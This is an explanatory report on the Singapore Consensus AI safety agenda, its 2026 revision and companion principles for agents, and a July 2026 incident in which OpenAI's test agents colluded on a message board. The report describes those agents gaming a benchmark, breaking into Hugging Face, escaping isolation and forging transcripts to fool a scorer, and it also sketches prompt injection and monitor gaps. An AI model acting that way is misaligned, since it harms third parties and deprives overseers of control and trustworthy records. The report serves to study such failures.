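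For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The first four safety tests therefore provide little information beyond what a researcher could get from a general test. A company could train a larger model, report higher scores on all four and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". More capable models tended to do worse on the last two tests, so a company that improved its results there has probably done some separate safety work.

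The criticism applies to parts of the Singapore agenda, especially scalable oversight. It may also apply to the survey's top-ranked area, since one respondent worried that research on how new abilities emerge could speed up the development of dangerous ones. In the 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues say they are interested in making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", but the two goals can be hard to separate in practice.

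Research that relies on a safety test can still be useful when the test correlates highly with capability across models, because the test can show whether a safety method improves a particular model. Ren and colleagues accept this for one measure of how well a model judges its own uncertainty. The agenda also includes much work on goals that conflict with capability, such as removing dangerous knowledge and resisting attacks, and it distinguishes honesty from getting facts right. Ren and colleagues recommend that the makers of new safety tests report each test's correlation with capability. Researchers who follow the agenda could do this with little extra work, and it would help funders see what they are paying for.

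### Too much about superintelligence, or too little

Ren and colleagues observe that scalable oversight had attracted little interest from most AI researchers, and they list the argument that monitoring and other tools could do the same job. Qiao and colleagues consider criminal misuse, false information and failures of critical systems the most pressing concerns. They also think catastrophic risks need early assessment because so little is known about what could trigger them. Neither work was a response to the Singapore agenda, but a reader who shared these views might want the agenda to give more space to present harms.

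Ren and colleagues quote the view that preventing malicious use is a distraction, because nobody knows how to control artificial general intelligence and it would kill everyone no matter who built it. They give it as an example of an intuitive argument that researchers should not rely on. Someone who holds this view would consider much of the Singapore Consensus's agenda irrelevant, including filters that block questions about weapons.

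The 2025 report devotes no more than two of its about 29 pages to loss of control, one of seven topics in risk assessment, although it returns to methods for overseeing very capable systems in its section on control. Its contributors include people from both sides of the argument. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, while Rumman Chowdhury's group, Humane Intelligence, looks for flaws such as bias in existing AI products.

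They could support the same agenda partly because many of the methods are useful either way. A tool that monitors an agent can catch an ordinary mistake as well as an attempt to escape oversight. The choice is harder for research that would matter mainly for systems far beyond human ability. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, nine people rated one such method, in which weaker AI systems help to train stronger ones in repeated steps. They gave it 4.00 for importance but only 3.22 for tractability, which measured how likely $10 million over two years was to achieve anything measurable.

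## May to July 2026: the second meeting and the revised agenda

The organisers held a second meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026 to update the agenda. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange* (2026) says the update was needed because new training methods had made models much more capable over the previous year. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, and the meeting lasted two days instead of one. Bengio and colleagues sent everyone a draft and revised it several times in response to comments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* (2026) was out by 9 July, when a listing of Tegmark's papers included its abstract. The writers therefore had about six or seven weeks for revisions after the meeting, compared with 12 days in 2025.

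### The committee and the contributors

All eight members of the 2025 planning committee stayed on what was now called the steering committee. Six people joined them:

- Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore;
- Wan Sie Lee of IMDA;
- Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers;
- Brian Tse of Concordia AI;
- Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, who had helped to found the International Dialogues on AI Safety;
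- Bowen Zhou of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The first committee consisted entirely of academics, whereas this one included an official and an industry representative. Five of its 14 members worked at Chinese organisations, compared with two of eight in 2025.

Bengio and colleagues name about 120 people, including the writers and the secretariat. Only about 35 of them had contributed to the 2025 report. The agreement of so many newcomers adds some support for the agenda, though they were commenting on an existing text.

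The most important newcomers came from Chinese companies. No Chinese AI company had been on the list in 2025, but Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group each had a contributor in 2026. People who know how such companies train and release models could now object to proposals they found unworkable. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers of leading open-weight models, still had no contributors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all had contributors again. The organisers had listed Dan Hendrycks under xAI in 2025 but now listed him under the Center for AI Safety.

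The contributors also included an official from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme, and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. As in 2025, no US federal agency was on the list.

Two non-profits played a larger part in the drafting than before. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had seven people on the list and Concordia AI had four, and both supplied writers and secretariat members. One of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, worked for Concordia AI. The other two, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had helped write the 2025 report.

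### A year of incidents

In 2025, the contributors had discussed many harms as possibilities, but a year later Bengio and colleagues could point to incidents. In September 2025, Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to use its Claude models for largely automated cyberattacks. Then new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. These discoveries help defenders only if they can repair the flaws before attackers use them, so the 2026 report recommends research on faster patching.

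Sexual imagery was another growing problem. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, estimated that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse increased by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. An increase that large usually means the starting number was very low, so a Unicef figure gives a better idea of the scale. In 11 countries, 1.2 million children said that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

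Chatbots had also harmed vulnerable users, sometimes by encouraging dangerous beliefs or plans. OpenAI's tests had not detected that a version of GPT-4o flattered people so much that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. It may be possible to notice such problems sooner with few resources. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of posts on the online forum r/ChatGPT that found a sharp rise in discussion of emotional dependence nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it.

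The 2026 report's discussion of biological weapons is partly a forecast. Several developers said their tests could no longer rule out a "high" risk, and Bengio and colleagues write that a major AI-assisted attack "may be possible within months or years". They cite the laboratory trial with 153 novices as an example of research on this question but do not mention that its main result was inconclusive.

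### Societal resilience

Because prevention had failed so often, Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth area alongside risk assessment, development and control. Song and colleagues had given resilience one paragraph. The topic grew partly because methods for tracing models, content and computing power moved there from control. The new material covers how to prepare for attacks and accidents, and the rules and institutions that AI agents will need.

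Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a good example of preparation. Suppose someone uses an open-weight model to plan the production of a dangerous virus and orders the DNA from a commercial supplier. If the supplier compares every order with the sequences of known pathogens, it can refuse this order, whatever the model's output was. Screening works only if suppliers around the world do it, because otherwise a customer can go to one that does not.

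This kind of protection fits with defence in depth because a DNA supplier does not depend on the AI developer's decisions, so it is less likely to fail at the same time as the developer's safeguards. One could object that resilience moves the cost of unsafe products from AI developers to hospitals, schools and other companies. Bengio and colleagues present resilience as an addition to prevention, but they do not discuss who should pay.

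They also want AI tools that help defenders more than attackers, better public understanding of scams and fake content, and institutions that can recover from disruption. They note that people get better at handling disruptions with practice, but that serious disruptions offer few chances to practise. They therefore see the cyberattacks expected after Mythos Preview as preparation for more dangerous ones later.

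AI agents need institutions because they increasingly deal with strangers. Shared credentials for identifying agents are developing fastest, while tools for detecting and correcting harmful behaviour still exist mainly inside individual companies. Some popular agents also ignore robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should leave alone. Bengio and colleagues suggest systems of reputation, mediation and contracts for agents, but they doubt that existing institutions will adapt fast enough.

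### Open-weight models

Song and colleagues had discussed open-weight models mainly in a paragraph on tampering. The 2026 report gives these models their own section because the best of them were by then an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability.

This gap limits how long the safeguards on a closed model can protect the public. For example, a company might release a closed model in January with filters that block help with cyberattacks. If the gap is 3 to 12 months, anyone may be able to download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards, starting sometime between April and the following January. The filters are still useful, mainly because they give defenders time.

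Open-weight models distribute power and make safety research easier, and Bengio and colleagues do not conclude that developers should stop publishing model weights. Some models might be too dangerous to publish but acceptable as closed products, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power. A third group might pose major risks either way. To tell these cases apart, developers need to test what a model can do after someone has retrained it for harm. Such tests were still uncommon, and researchers did not know how to estimate the worst case reliably. The 2026 report also recommends better unlearning methods and filtering training data. In experiments, filtering had made models far harder to retrain for harm.

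### Agents and groups of agents

By 2026, ordinary users could let an agent control a browser or a whole computer, often with access to their email and private files. OpenClaw, free software for running such agents, had become one of the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. In July 2025, an agent had deleted a software company's entire codebase.

Testing the underlying model is not enough to show that an agent is safe. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which language models were often more likely to carry out harmful requests when working as agents than when working as chatbots. Developers therefore also have to consider the agent's instructions, tools and environment. One basic precaution is sandboxing, which restricts an agent to an environment where its mistakes can do little damage.

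Groups of agents bring other problems, which depend on whether the agents work for the same person. When they do, the main dangers are mistakes in delegation and errors that spread between agents. If a task has ten steps, each done by a different agent that succeeds 99% of the time, the task fails about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰), even if no agent's error causes another's.

When agents work for different people, they may fail to coordinate, get into conflict or cooperate in ways that hurt everyone else. For example, the pricing agents of two rival shops might learn to keep prices high without being told to. Researchers had made progress on such problems with techniques for simpler AI systems, but according to Bengio and colleagues, nobody had yet applied those techniques to the most advanced ones.

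### AI used inside companies

Before releasing their most capable models, developers usually use them internally without outside oversight. In 2026, they were using these models throughout their organisations, including to build new models, run safety tests and supervise other AI systems. Bengio and colleagues worry that automated research might speed up progress until society can no longer manage it, and that a company which hands its oversight to AI may no longer know whether that oversight works.

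Suppose an AI monitor checks 10,000 actions a day and reports 20 of them to staff. If the staff examine only those 20, they will find the monitor's false alarms but not the dangerous actions it missed. To find these, they also have to check some of the other 9,980. If 1% of those are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one. Sampling works only if people can still recognise a dangerous action, which becomes harder as the models do more advanced work.

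The 2026 report recommends basic measurements of how far companies have automated their research. These include how work is divided between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert their controls, and whether automated safety research keeps up with automated work on capabilities. It also recommends secure ways for public authorities to learn about internal systems powerful enough to fall under regulation.

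Bengio and colleagues cite the paper *Safetywashing* and warn that methods for supervising very capable systems could also help a company build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. In the 2025 report, Song and colleagues had recommended research on these methods without such a warning.

### Priorities by policy area

The 2026 report still excludes policy research, but it begins with a guide that sorts the research by the problems policymakers deal with:

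- cyber misuse;
- biological and chemical security;
- child safety and image-based abuse;
- mental health and consumer protection;
- AI agents in the economy;
- open-weight models;
- loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development.

This arrangement helps readers who start with a problem instead of a method. An official responsible for child safety, for example, can see that filters for training data, safeguards that survive retraining and labels for AI-generated content are all relevant to her work. She can also see that the science in this field is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. She might then fund work on standards before more research.

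The guide comes closer to setting priorities than anything in the 2025 report. Bengio and colleagues say it gives the research directions experts consider most urgent in each area, but they do not rank the areas or the items within them. The guide does not refer to the sections on honesty, interpretability or mathematical verification. Bengio and colleagues do not say that the contributors thought these subjects less urgent, though readers could infer it from the omission.

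### What became smaller or disappeared

The main text grew from about 29 pages to about 42. Even so, several subjects from the 2025 report lost their place:

| Subject | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement science | A section | A few remarks on reliable benchmarks |
| Model editing | A section | Only passing mentions |
| Deliberately flawed test models | A section | Absent |
| Corrigibility | A paragraph | Absent |
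| Containment | A paragraph | Mainly sandboxing for agents |
| Off-switches and human override | A paragraph on each | Covered in the companion report on agents |
| Preventing others from copying a model's abilities | A paragraph | Absent |

Bengio and colleagues give no reason for these changes, and their list of key updates mentions only additions. The new report is longer, so a lack of space does not obviously explain the cuts. Some may result from hurried editing. For example, the overview of the section on development still lists model editing as a topic. Turnover among contributors may also have played a part. Malo Bourgon, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute did much of the early work on corrigibility, contributed in 2025 but is not on the 2026 list of contributors.

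Two of the omissions, measurement science and models with known faults, are hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. Evaluation awareness had made it less certain what safety tests measure, which is a reason to give measurement science more attention. Bengio and colleagues also say that nobody can yet verify whether AI systems that supervise other AI systems are trustworthy. Models with known faults would be a natural way to test such supervisors.

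The discussion of loss of control changed too. The original Singapore Consensus quoted the International AI Safety Report on how widely experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. The 2026 report omits this passage, though it presents no evidence that experts had since come to agree. It instead refers to credible fears among scientists that some AI systems could become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". It also adds the possibility that people might lose control gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and political influence, without any system resisting its operators.

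### Three admissions

The 2026 report has a conclusion, which the 2025 report lacked. In it, Bengio and colleagues say they found a high level of agreement on priorities, but that not all contributors agree on how to rank them. They publish no figures on either point.

They also say in the executive summary that known methods could have prevented "many" recent incidents, but the section on development says only that some were "likely" preventable, and there is no list that readers could check. The conclusion adds that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the danger, but that market incentives were not enough to make companies act.

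Better methods may not help if a company does not use the ones it already has. Bengio and colleagues respond in part by calling for research into what happens inside organisations that leave out known safeguards. They also strengthen the 2025 warning that technical solutions are not sufficient, now calling them "far from sufficient". They ask policymakers to require more information from developers, since researchers cannot study incidents that companies keep to themselves.

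The last acknowledged limitation is that the contributors wrote in English and came from only some parts of the world, while an estimated 6.8 billion people did not use generative AI at all. Bengio and colleagues still describe the result as a "global understanding".

### The companion report on agents

A separate *Companion Report on Agentic Risk Management* begins on page 62 of the 2026 report. The main report covers open research questions, while the companion describes what companies and governments already do or recommend. The companion meets a practical need, because people increasingly give agents access to sensitive information, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026) points out.

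Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles and assign each to the stage where it matters most, though most of them apply throughout an agent's life. They do not grade the principles one by one, so the last column of this table draws on their remarks about each:

| Stage | Principle | What it requires | State of practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | Giving an agent only the access its current task needs | Clear agreement and many working tools |
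| | Traceable identity | Being able to tell which agent acted, and for whom | Cloud companies offer it, but short-lived agents are difficult to identify |
| | Auditability | Keeping records from which people can reconstruct an agent's actions | Broad agreement and established logging tools |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Matching tests and release rules to an agent's independence and setting | Methods still developing |
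| | Adversarial resilience | Withstanding, detecting and recovering from attacks | Tests exist, but defences may fail against new attacks |
| | Multi-agent stability | Preventing failures from spreading between agents | Among the newest principles, with many open problems |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Checking that an agent still behaves as it did when approved | Emerging |
| | Interruptibility | Being able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent | Agreement on stopping agents, while reversing their actions is newer |
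| | Legibility | Explaining an agent's decisions in terms people can understand | Long-standing legal demands, but limited methods |
| | Human oversight | Having people decide at set points | Common, but people may approve requests without reading them |

The more mature principles mostly come from computer security, where engineers limited access and kept logs long before AI agents existed. Principles about how agents behave in groups or over long periods don't have this history.

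### Least privilege in a dental clinic

Suppose a dental clinic with 6,000 patients uses an agent to reschedule appointments. A dentist is ill on Tuesday, and the agent has to offer new times to her 14 patients.

The simplest setup would give the agent the receptionist's password, and with it access to every patient's records. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent would get permission only to read and move those 14 appointments, see the patients' names and phone numbers, and text them. The permission would expire when the job was finished. To book one of the patients at another clinic, the agent would have to ask the receptionist first.

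The difference matters if someone takes over the agent. One patient might reply with a message that contains hidden instructions to send him all the patient data the agent can find, an attack called prompt injection. An agent with the receptionist's password could send him the records of 6,000 people. The restricted agent could reveal at most the names and numbers of the other 13.

The clinic also needs to isolate the agent from the computer it runs on. Anthropic argues that this requires limits on both files and network connections, because an agent that escapes one limit can use the access it gains to get around the other. The developer can build checks that run before the agent uses a tool, the clinic decides what to allow, and the cloud company provides the isolated environment.

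A small clinic may not have anyone who understands these settings. Huawei's cloud division warns OpenClaw users not to save time by granting all permissions with a single click, which suggests that people do this. Safe default settings would probably help such users more than a longer list of recommendations.

### Stopping and reversing the same agent

Suppose the agent misreads the date and starts to cancel Thursday's appointments. To correct this, the receptionist must be able to interrupt it. Bengio and colleagues recommend several degrees of intervention. She could slow the agent down, pause it, tell it she meant Tuesday, or stop it altogether.

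The mechanism has to work outside the agent. If she can only ask the agent to stop, a faulty one may ignore the request. If the calendar program withdraws the agent's permission, the agent can't make any more changes, whatever it tries. Singapore's IMDA and China's cybersecurity standards committee both recommend such controls, and the European Union's AI Act requires a means of interrupting high-risk systems.

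Stopping the agent does not repair what it has already done. If the calendar program records the agent's changes as a group, the receptionist can restore all the Thursday appointments at once. Google Cloud calls such a record an "agent undo stack". But she cannot take back text messages patients have already read. If the agent sends one every ten seconds and she takes five minutes to notice and react, 30 people will have received a false cancellation. With a limit of one message a minute, only five people will have received one. A limit the clinic sets in advance therefore makes a later interruption more effective.

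Interruptibility covers the practical side of what the 2025 report discussed under off-switches and corrigibility. It is meant to ensure that an agent cannot interfere with its off-switch. Corrigibility research is about how to build an agent that has no reason to interfere, which would still matter if a very capable agent found a way around the protections on the switch. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might resist shutdown to preserve its goals, but they no longer recommend corrigibility research.

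### How strong the evidence is

The companion report relies largely on companies' own documents, including manuals, blog posts and replies to government consultations. When OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Huawei all describe similar precautions, this shows that the precautions are feasible and that competitors consider them sensible, but not how many incidents they prevent or how consistently the companies apply them. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

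Having human oversight in place does not mean that it works. Many agents ask for permission before important actions, but Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both warn that people who see too many requests begin to approve them out of habit. Anthropic also found that experienced users of its agents approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agents more often. These users may have learned when to pay attention, but the finding does not show whether they caught the important mistakes.

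Bengio and colleagues also list problems that the ten principles do not solve. Agents that improve themselves may change after passing their tests. Insurers do not yet know how to price an agent's failures. Nobody has settled how to retire an agent safely, which involves cancelling its credentials and stopping any other agents it has started. The most serious gap concerns agents that work exactly as designed but effectively pursue the wrong goals. The companion report covers agents that are compromised, misused or faulty, and leaves this broader risk to future work.

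## July to December 2026: a major incident and proposals for shared reporting

The 2026 report was out by 9 July. Two days later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has found in its models. The break-in gave researchers and governments a real case for testing the agenda's ideas about reporting incidents and letting outsiders examine models that companies use internally.

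### The attack and its motive

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August and examined about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

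OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to attack software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified flaw gave no way in.

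Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them set up a message board on an internal system that all the agents used, and within a few hours more than 50 others had joined. About 1,200 agents eventually took part and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag that they had not obtained through the intended flaw. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show them how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this mattered more to the agents than stealing answers. But OpenAI had never switched on this check, so the agents could apparently have submitted their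 flags and passed.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They took part because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. One agent organised much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the rest useful information.

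How common this willingness was depends on which agents one counts. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of the agents OpenAI launched attacked Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. The second figure is more worrying for anyone who plans to use agents in teams. It also fits Vaid's experiments, in which agents cheated far more often after seeing a teammate get away with it.

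### What oversight missed

OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). They had received earlier warnings. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it saw models escaping their isolated test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Agents had also been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June, 15 days before the attack, a model gained administrator access to the internal system that later hosted the main board.

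It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI stopped the attack. Activity fell sharply on 12 July because many agents' runs ended at about the same time, but Wijk and colleagues do not know why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access the next day. Agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

The incident also exposed a weakness in record-keeping. Auditability, one of the ten principles in the companion report on agents, depends on records that an agent cannot change. Agents at OpenAI developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. More elaborate forgeries would have been harder to find, so 7% is a minimum.

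The agents wrote openly about cheating for days and did not try to disguise their reasoning, so investigators could reconstruct their motives. This is encouraging for companies that monitor reasoning, but it also suggests that OpenAI's problem was partly inattention. Such monitoring is useful only if it covers the relevant runs and someone responds to what it finds.

Wijk and colleagues could not determine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, because their agreement with the company excluded that question. They had no access to the research model that was mainly responsible. Because each transcript was extremely long, they also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their account, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also say that their wish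 not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

### How close this came to a loss of control

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control". They could not have taken the attack into account. But their evidence was already old, because the source they cite for this judgement is the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. The July incident offers a newer test of the abilities on their list:

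| Ability | What the agents did | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and acting independently | Divided work among hundreds of agents over several days | Activity dropped when OpenAI's runs ended |
| Evading oversight | Communicated despite their supposed isolation and falsified parts of some transcripts | Had found no way to erase earlier entries by 13 July |
| Persuasion | Talked other agents into sacrificing their own tasks | The targets were other agents, not people |
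| Acquiring money or computing power | Ran code in a cloud workspace rented by another company's customer | Used it for easier access to the internet |
| Cyberattacks | Broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face shut them out after about two days |
| AI research | Studied ways to cheat on a benchmark | Not research that would produce a stronger model |

The judgement in the 2026 report still holds, but by a smaller margin than its wording implies. The agents depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and people regained control. But the agents used most of the listed abilities together and without instructions, whereas the 2026 report relies mainly on experiments that tested such abilities separately.

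The answer also depends on how "loss of control" is defined. The Singapore Consensus uses the term only when there is no clear way to regain control. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, uses it when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. For several days in July, OpenAI's staff could not direct or stop agents whose activity they did not know about. That could count as a temporary loss of control under the panel's definition, but not under the one in the Singapore Consensus.

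The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, about the July incident, on 21 September. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In July, the goal was to pass an impossible test by cheating, the ability was skill at hacking, and the environment was a poorly isolated network. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa and also sits on the steering committee of the Singapore agenda, so the panel and the committee are not fully independent.

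The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. Its more serious lesson is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better isolation would address the first problem but might not address the second, because a more capable agent could understand the barriers and plan around them.

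The incident does not show how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimates neither. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* points out that the end of the attack does not show that people will keep control of stronger systems. The panel's preliminary report in July had similarly found that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. This finding is compatible with the judgement in the 2026 report, since AI systems may be too weak to escape control even if nobody has a reliable method of controlling stronger ones.

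In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the incident was a failure of oversight by a company, and that the panel diverts attention from holding companies liable by treating it as a puzzle about the model's goals. OpenAI's decision to continue after the warnings in May supports their argument. However, the panel does name neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Liability would give a company a strong reason to act on a warning, but engineers would still need to find out why hundreds of agents joined an attack they recognised as wrong.

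### What shared reporting would add

Both editions of the Singapore agenda recommend that rivals share incident records so they can learn from each other's failures. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

Suppose a new kind of failure occurs ten times a year, each case is equally likely to happen at any of ten developers, and an analyst needs three cases to recognise a pattern. A given developer has about a 7% chance of seeing three or more cases in a year, while an analyst with records from all ten developers would see every case.

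The value of a shared collection depends on the quality of its reports. According to The Decoder, METR called for independent investigations that trace an agent's misbehaviour to its root causes. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

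The investigation at OpenAI covered none of these three questions. It improved over time because OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more transcripts after they pointed out gaps. But the company chose the dates they could examine and had to approve every question, whereas a public aviation accident investigator can ask how an airline trained a pilot without the airline's permission.

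Reports from leading developers would also miss incidents that involve open-weight models, which anyone can run privately. Perrigo wrote in late July that observers commonly put these models three to six months behind the closed models that attacked Hugging Face. Many AI companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not.

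### Singapore's proposals and the US-China channel

Some diplomats supported incident reporting before the 2026 report came out. At a summit in New Delhi in February, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, stressed its importance in a discussion that also included leaders from Singapore and Malaysia, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Governments that took up the idea later in the year could have gotten it from somewhere other than the Singapore Consensus.

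On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, like the one on climate change. He also said the world might need a body to set common technical standards for AI, and named the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. The headline *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) makes this sound firmer than it was. Balakrishnan asked countries to consider a convention and did not present terms for one.

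He was similarly tentative at an Asia Society event, where he asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" He opposed a halt to AI development and compared safeguards to the brakes and seat belts of a fast car. But he also called loss of control a real risk and said that anyone who claimed absolute control of an AI system's kill switch "is fooling you", according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). His reported remarks in New York deal with standards and institutions rather than incident reports, and do not mention the Singapore Consensus.

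On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot scheme for reporting incidents, which is closer to what the agenda recommends than a convention would be. A pilot can also start with a few willing participants, without the long negotiations a convention needs among countries that may disagree about its purpose.

After a summit at the White House in September, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) In an emergency, such a channel could let one government warn the other about an attack by runaway agents before the other government mistook it for a deliberate one. But it is not a shared collection of records that researchers could learn from.

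The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

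These talks are evidence that rivals can discuss AI safety at the highest level, but the two governments still appear divided. At the September summit, Xi Jinping urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times. An incident channel may be acceptable to both governments because it limits neither side's development of AI. Its value will depend on whether they use it even when a report would embarrass them. The Singapore Consensus, whose contributors included researchers from both countries, had recommended sharing information about incidents, but there is no clear evidence that it led to the channel.

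### An outside look at AI research inside Anthropic

A model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin notes that Europe's AI rules may not cover that model. Bengio and colleagues had called for outside authorities to be told more about such models, especially where companies use AI to speed up their own research. In November, METR published an assessment that shows how much a company might let outsiders see.

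Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

Readers cannot properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up their own work. That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research could also serve as instructions. The idea that rivals gain from sharing safety information therefore has a limit. To show convincingly that its research is speeding up, a company may have to disclose the cause, which it would especially want to keep from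 competitors.

The assessment was still useful because METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which outsiders could hardly have discovered from published material. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing does not show that METR's work prompted the decision.

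METR saw the data only because Anthropic agreed to show it. If a public authority had the secure access that Bengio and colleagues recommend, it could read the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors. It could also ask for measurements that a company had not offered.
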